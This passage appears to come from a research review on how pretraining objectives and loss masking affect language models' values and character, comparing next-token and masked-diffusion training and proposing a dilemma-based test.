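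Text and objective don't explain everything, since the early and late models of Minder and colleagues learned to predict the same tokens with the same loss and still differed. They also removed the loss on harmful documents, so the model still received these documents as input but learned to predict only the comments on them. In their smaller models, this eliminated most of the improvement in following the written values. Since the text was the same, a model's tendencies can also depend on which parts of the text it has to predict.

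A fuller test would train one model on next-token prediction and another on a different objective, using the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) makes this kind of comparison between next-token and masked diffusion models. The models shared a transformer design and training settings, and differed only in what they predicted and whether they could attend to later tokens. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) mixes the two objectives and reports that giving masked prediction a weight of about 1/64 improves the use of context on both sides without making next-token prediction worse. These experiments compare performance, and Balestriero and LeCun's comparison on photo captions measured features, so none of them shows whether the objective changes values or other character traits.

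There is reason to expect similar characters from next-token prediction and masked-word prediction, because a model that fills in hidden words also benefits from representing who wrote them and can infer this from the text on both sides. The choice of objective probably has more influence on tendencies that come from how a model produces text, such as greater accuracy when the right answer is a common phrase. Researchers could test for differences in character by giving both models the same post-training and comparing their choices in the dilemmas that Tice and colleagues used.
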